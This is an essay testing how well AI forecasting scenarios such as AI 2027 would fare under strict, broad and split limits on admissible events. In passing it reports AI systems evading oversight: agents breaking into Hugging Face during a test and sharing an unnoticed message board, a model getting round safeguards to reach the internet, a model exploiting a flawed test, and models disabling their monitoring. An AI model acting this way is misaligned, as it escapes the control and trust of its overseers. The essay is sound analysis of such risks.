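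*AI 2027* concedes that its task is impossible. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but with even fewer past cases to draw on. It still considers the attempt worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan, and it reports that writing out the whole sequence raised questions and connections that had been missed. This is a fair reply to the objection that the exercise is pointless, but it doesn't make any particular step more plausible. The comparison with Taiwan is also a little generous, since officers who play that game have better information to start from, such as roughly how many ships each side has.

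*AI 2027* also invited people to argue with it by writing other scenarios, and offered prizes. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* keeps most of its technical assumptions and changes mainly the politics, starting with a fall in share prices in mid-2025. Its author calls it only "semi-plausible" and wants it to show that the original ending isn't inevitable. Because the technology is much the same in both, readers can see how much depends on political choices. Levy asks historians to compare rival counterfactuals for a similar reason.

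In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. It chose them for diversity as well as plausibility, so that policymakers could look for policies that work in all of them. A policy that works in four of the five may be a better choice than one that works very well in the most likely scenario but fails in the others.

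The Centre for Future Generations consulted its own staff and an independent group of experts, and exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. This is sensible, but it means that an idea found in several scenarios may have come from one source. A reader who counts how many scenarios include an event could easily mistake a borrowed idea for independent agreement.

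### Three possible limits

Someone who still wants a limit like Ferguson's has at least three to choose from. Each needs a cut-off date, because otherwise a scenario could meet the limit just by being published.

The strict limit allows only options on record, meaning those a decision-maker has discussed in a dated document or public statement. This is closest to the narrow reading of Ferguson's rule.

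The broad limit allows any option that someone has described in a dated source, whether or not that person had any power. It matches the reading of Ferguson's rule under which any contemporary's thoughts count.

Under the split limit, a scenario can include a person's choice only if records show that decision-makers were considering it. An accident, a discovery or the behaviour of an AI system needs no such record, but the author has to describe a mechanism that could produce it and give evidence that the mechanism is real. This differs from Ferguson's rule but still requires records for choices, where they are most informative.

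The table shows how the limits would treat five events, each judged from the time before it could happen.

| Event | Strict limit | Broad limit | Split limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, as seen from Washington in 1941 | Excludes it: the plan was secret | Admits it only if somebody had already described it | Excludes it: the plan was secret |
| Someone crashes an airliner into the Capitol, as seen in 2000 | Excludes it | Admits it, if a novel counts as a source | Excludes it |
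| Malware accidentally disables part of a nuclear command network | Excludes it: nobody would choose it | Admits it: Johnson has described it | Admits it, if the two networks are connected in the way he supposes |
| The president shuts down trailing AI companies | Admits it only if officials have discussed it | Admits it: *AI 2027* describes it | Admits it only if officials have discussed it |
| An AI system hides its aims from its developers | Excludes it: nobody would choose it | Admits it: people have long discussed it | Admits it, if tests show systems doing something similar |

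Strictly limiting AI scenarios to options that decision-makers are visibly considering would exclude almost everything that makes AI dangerous, because it would cover only what people in power do on purpose and talk about. The limit might still suit a narrow question, such as which of three bills a legislature will pass this year.

People have published so much about AI that a determined author could find a source for nearly any event, so the broad limit would exclude only what nobody had yet written down. The example of nineteenth-century physics suggests that some of what it excluded could be important.

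The split limit works best for accidents and the behaviour of machines, because it requires evidence relevant to them. It is weak on secret choices, such as the plans Japan would have kept from Schelling's planners, who needed to consider what Japan might do. An author could repair the limit by accepting other evidence about an opponent's choices, such as his capabilities, interests and past conduct, as Lebow would in studying the men who might have led the Soviet Union instead of Gorbachev. But then the limit would no longer require a record even for decisions, and the author would have to persuade readers that he had judged the opponent correctly.

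It can also be hard to say whether an event is a human choice. In Johnson's story, Chinese leaders give launch authority to AI-powered systems before the missiles are fired. Under the split limit, their decision to delegate would need a record. If a system then recommended a strike and an officer had two minutes to overrule it, the author would need evidence of how the system was likely to behave and of what officers do under that kind of pressure. The leaders' statements would contain very little evidence about the officers.

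## What would such a limit have kept and missed in AI since April 2025?

Historians can test Ferguson's rule on events that happened, and a similar test works for the three limits on AI scenarios. It uses an imaginary author writing on 2 April 2025 about the next twenty months. The strict limit would allow him only options that decision-makers had discussed, and the broad limit would allow anything that anyone had described. The split limit would require a decision-maker's record only where people make the choice. The record stops on 2 April so that *AI 2027*, which appeared the next day, doesn't count as a source.

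### The record on 2 April 2025

Two leading AI companies had published conditions under which they would stop training or developing a model. Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, that it would not continue developing a model whose risks it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards.

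Their chief executives had talked about going more slowly too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that his company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

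Anthropic had also considered that AI might speed up AI research. Under its policy in force in April 2025, AI advancing as much in one year as it previously had in two would count as a danger sign.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and signed another, meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. The commission can only advise Congress, so it is debatable whether its proposal counts as an option on record.

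The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave the European Commission the power to make a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market. American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

People without that kind of power had proposed more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it while setting up his own AI company, so outsiders and decision-makers already overlapped. A year later, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help.

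There was also some evidence about the models themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI described how one of its models had got round a broken cybersecurity test by exploiting a mistake in the company's setup. A few months later Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that several leading models sometimes tried to disable their monitoring when this helped them pursue a goal they had been given.

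### Eight events from 2026

*AI 2027* depends on four developments: AI systems act against their developers' wishes, AI speeds up AI research, somebody decides whether to slow down, and the United States and China compete or make a deal. The list below gives two events for each, all from July to November 2026. The two slowdowns are by different companies, and the two international events are agreements between Trump and Xi.

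In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that the company noticed this only after the break-in. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September another OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

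OpenAI responded to the September incident by stopping the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic had no such incident, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in building a large language model, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

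The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR spent months investigating Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. On 30 November Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it will wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models.

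*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that in November the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement issued after the talks includes this agreement, so a historian who relied on the official papers would not know about it.

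### What each limit keeps

The table sorts the eight events by who had considered something like them before 2 April 2025, and then applies the three limits.

| Event in 2026 | Who had considered it | Strict | Broad | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No one's decision | Excludes it | Admits it | Admits it: a model had exploited a flawed test |
| An OpenAI model gains unauthorised internet access | No one's decision | Excludes it | Admits it | Admits it, for the same reason |
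| AI roughly doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | Decision-makers: Anthropic's policy | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| Anthropic introduces a waiting period | Only others: the scientists in Beijing | Excludes it | Admits it | Excludes it |
| OpenAI pauses training | Decision-makers: OpenAI's framework | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Decision-makers: Anthropic's policy | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
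| The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Decision-makers: the Geneva talks | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| Trump and Xi agree on human control of military AI | Decision-makers: Biden and Xi in 2024 | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |

The strict limit keeps five of the eight events, the split limit seven and the broad limit all eight.

The strict limit keeps five of the eight, but the three it loses include both failures of control. It keeps OpenAI's pause but excludes the incident that led to it, so an author who followed the limit would have had to give the company another reason to stop training. An account of 1914 that included the cabinet's debates but not the shooting in Sarajevo would have the same gap. The Hugging Face break-in also changed the argument about slowing down. According to thezvi, a letter had already called on people to prepare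 to slow frontier AI development, and many became far more alarmed as they learned more about the break-in.

The broad limit's perfect score does not count in its favor, because by April 2025 people had also published predictions that AI would cure most diseases, put everyone out of work, stagnate, or cause human extinction.

The split limit does well because it treats the two failures of control differently from the decisions. OpenAI and Apollo Research had already seen models do similar things on a small scale, which was much better evidence than anything a minister or chief executive had said. But the split limit misses Anthropic's waiting period, a human choice that no decision-maker's record supports. Amodei described the waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He had much more reason to want one in November 2026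 than in April 2025, because AI was by then visibly speeding up his own company's research. A record frozen in advance can't include options that people consider only after later events give them a reason to.

The agreements with China also fit the strict limit less well than the table suggests, because the record for both comes from the Biden administration. In April 2025 Trump had just revoked Biden's order on AI, and a sensible author might have concluded that Biden's talks with China were finished too. The strict limit allows the author to write about new talks but doesn't indicate how likely they are.

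A rule like Ferguson's can make two errors: it can exclude options that were open, or let in options that were closed. The table can only reveal the first. As far as is publicly known, Congress has not set up the Manhattan-style programme, and companies are still competing to build the most capable systems. One of them, Anthropic, sold shares to the public in November 2026. But an option that nobody took up in twenty months may still have been open, as British neutrality was in 1914.

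### How far the count can be trusted

The count depends heavily on how precisely one describes each event. "OpenAI pauses training" matches a written policy, but "OpenAI pauses training because a model got round its security" is a much weaker match. OpenAI had promised to stop when a model's risk rating reached a certain level and had said nothing about this kind of incident. Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, which is much narrower than human control of all military decisions that use AI. Their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva, but a channel for reporting incidents seems to have been a new commitment.

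When events are described this narrowly, only two pass the strict limit. The acceleration at Anthropic passes because the company had named a doubling in advance. Its delay of pretraining passes because it is close to the company's promise to wait until its safeguards were good enough. The broad limit would miss fewer events, but it would probably miss the waiting period and the agents' shared message board. Nobody can be certain of that without searching everything written about AI before April 2025.

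Historians face the same difficulty when they ask what caused the 1848 revolution in Paris. The right level of detail for a scenario depends on what the reader needs. A government planning for an emergency can do a lot with "an AI company loses control of its agents during a test", but an engineer who wants to prevent the emergency needs to know about the message board.

Someone could also dispute an event's category. Anthropic's managers chose to use AI in their research, but they didn't choose how much it would speed up the work. If the acceleration counts as an accident, the strict limit keeps four events instead of five. The split limit still keeps seven, because there was evidence in 2025 that AI could help write code.

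Eight events are also very few. They aren't a random sample, and they aren't independent, since one of OpenAI's incidents led to its pause. Even in a random sample, five successes out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 86 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence interval.

Hindsight also affects which developments get chosen. Taking the four from *AI 2027* helps a little, because it predates them, but leaves out anything *AI 2027* didn't cover. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, which fits none of the four headings. The strict limit would have looked worse on a list with more discoveries, since no one can decide that a theorem will turn out to be provable, and better on a list with more meetings and agreements.

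Hindsight does the most damage in the search for precedents. Anyone who knows that Anthropic introduced a waiting period can go back through the proposals of 2023 and 2024 and find the scientists in Beijing. An author in April 2025 would have had the same documents but no way to tell which ones mattered. The table therefore makes all three limits look better than they should, especially the broad one. In a fairer test, one person would list the options on record today, and another would compare the list with events in 2028.

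### How *AI 2027* has done by its authors' own reckoning

*AI 2027* was based on trend extrapolation and war games, without a limit like Ferguson's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compares its scenario with events. It gives each numerical prediction a pace score, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It puts the overall pace of progress at about 65 per cent of what it had predicted, and judges most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace.

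The results for 2025 were mixed. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI system would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion predicted. Its market value reached 500 billion dollars in October, four months later than in the scenario. One of its authors has since replied to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue has moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuation is now roughly on trend.

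The overall score also depends on how the authors average the predictions. They group them into categories and average the categories, which gives a pace between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 per cent, but seven are about computing power, and the authors think that gives the subject too much weight. Their reason is good, but they are grading their own work, and their choice lowers the result.

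In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. In November they changed their minds sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share works out as:

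2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

This is close to their figure. They calculate that it puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather do without its human researchers than without the AI. All of them now expect one to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

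The February grade, which put the scenario at about 65 per cent of its predicted speed, averages test scores, revenue, computing power and several other quantities. The November update, which puts it five months ahead, covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research. In February the authors thought this speed-up was behind pace. Nobody has yet regraded the scenario's other predictions against the events of the autumn.

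The November figure is also uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and at the lower end the scenario might not be behind events at all. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

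Readers of the report disagree about what to conclude. Anthropic's policy defines a "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, is among the more confident readers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than half.

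Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, disagrees more fundamentally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares *AI 2027* with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that between June and October, the length of task AI could complete four times out of five in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. He uses very little data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released data of the same quality. He and METR may therefore both be right about the companies they looked at. They may also be measuring different things, since an AI that does badly on long and messy projects could still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones.

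Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the February grade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that specialists, the public and professional forecasters had nearly all expected too little. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. This somewhat supports the strict limit, which relies on what such people say. Gary Marcus's example of driverless cars suggests that executives' promises about their products are unreliable, but Todd thinks that for AI capabilities over this period, anyone who allowed up to eighteen months for what was promised in six would have done pretty well. The executives' statements were much less useful for predicting break-ins.

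### The same eight events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains rough versions of seven of the eight events, all but the waiting period. By that loose standard, it does as well as the split limit and better than the strict one, because it includes the two failures of control. It could include an AI system that deceives its makers because its authors didn't need anyone in power to have planned for one.

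*AI 2027* was less successful with the details. It placed the first alarming incidents in October 2027, but they began in July 2026. The companies themselves slowed down within months, without any vote by a White House committee. The authors expected to get details wrong. On the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely.

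Keeping to options on record would have corrected some of this. Both companies had published conditions for stopping, whereas a White House committee with the power to halt a company's research was the authors' own idea. An author who began from the companies' written policies might well have had the companies act first. That is a good reason to consult the record, but it doesn't require excluding everything else.

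The record would not have helped with another mistake, which may matter more. In the scenario, the fictional OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the real lead among the top American companies was between zero and two months. Leads depend on how well companies' models turn out and how quickly competitors catch up, and no policy statement would have revealed that in April 2025. The size of the lead also affects how much a company loses by pausing. OpenBrain could have stopped for six weeks and stayed ahead, but a delay as long as Anthropic's would use up most of a two-month lead.
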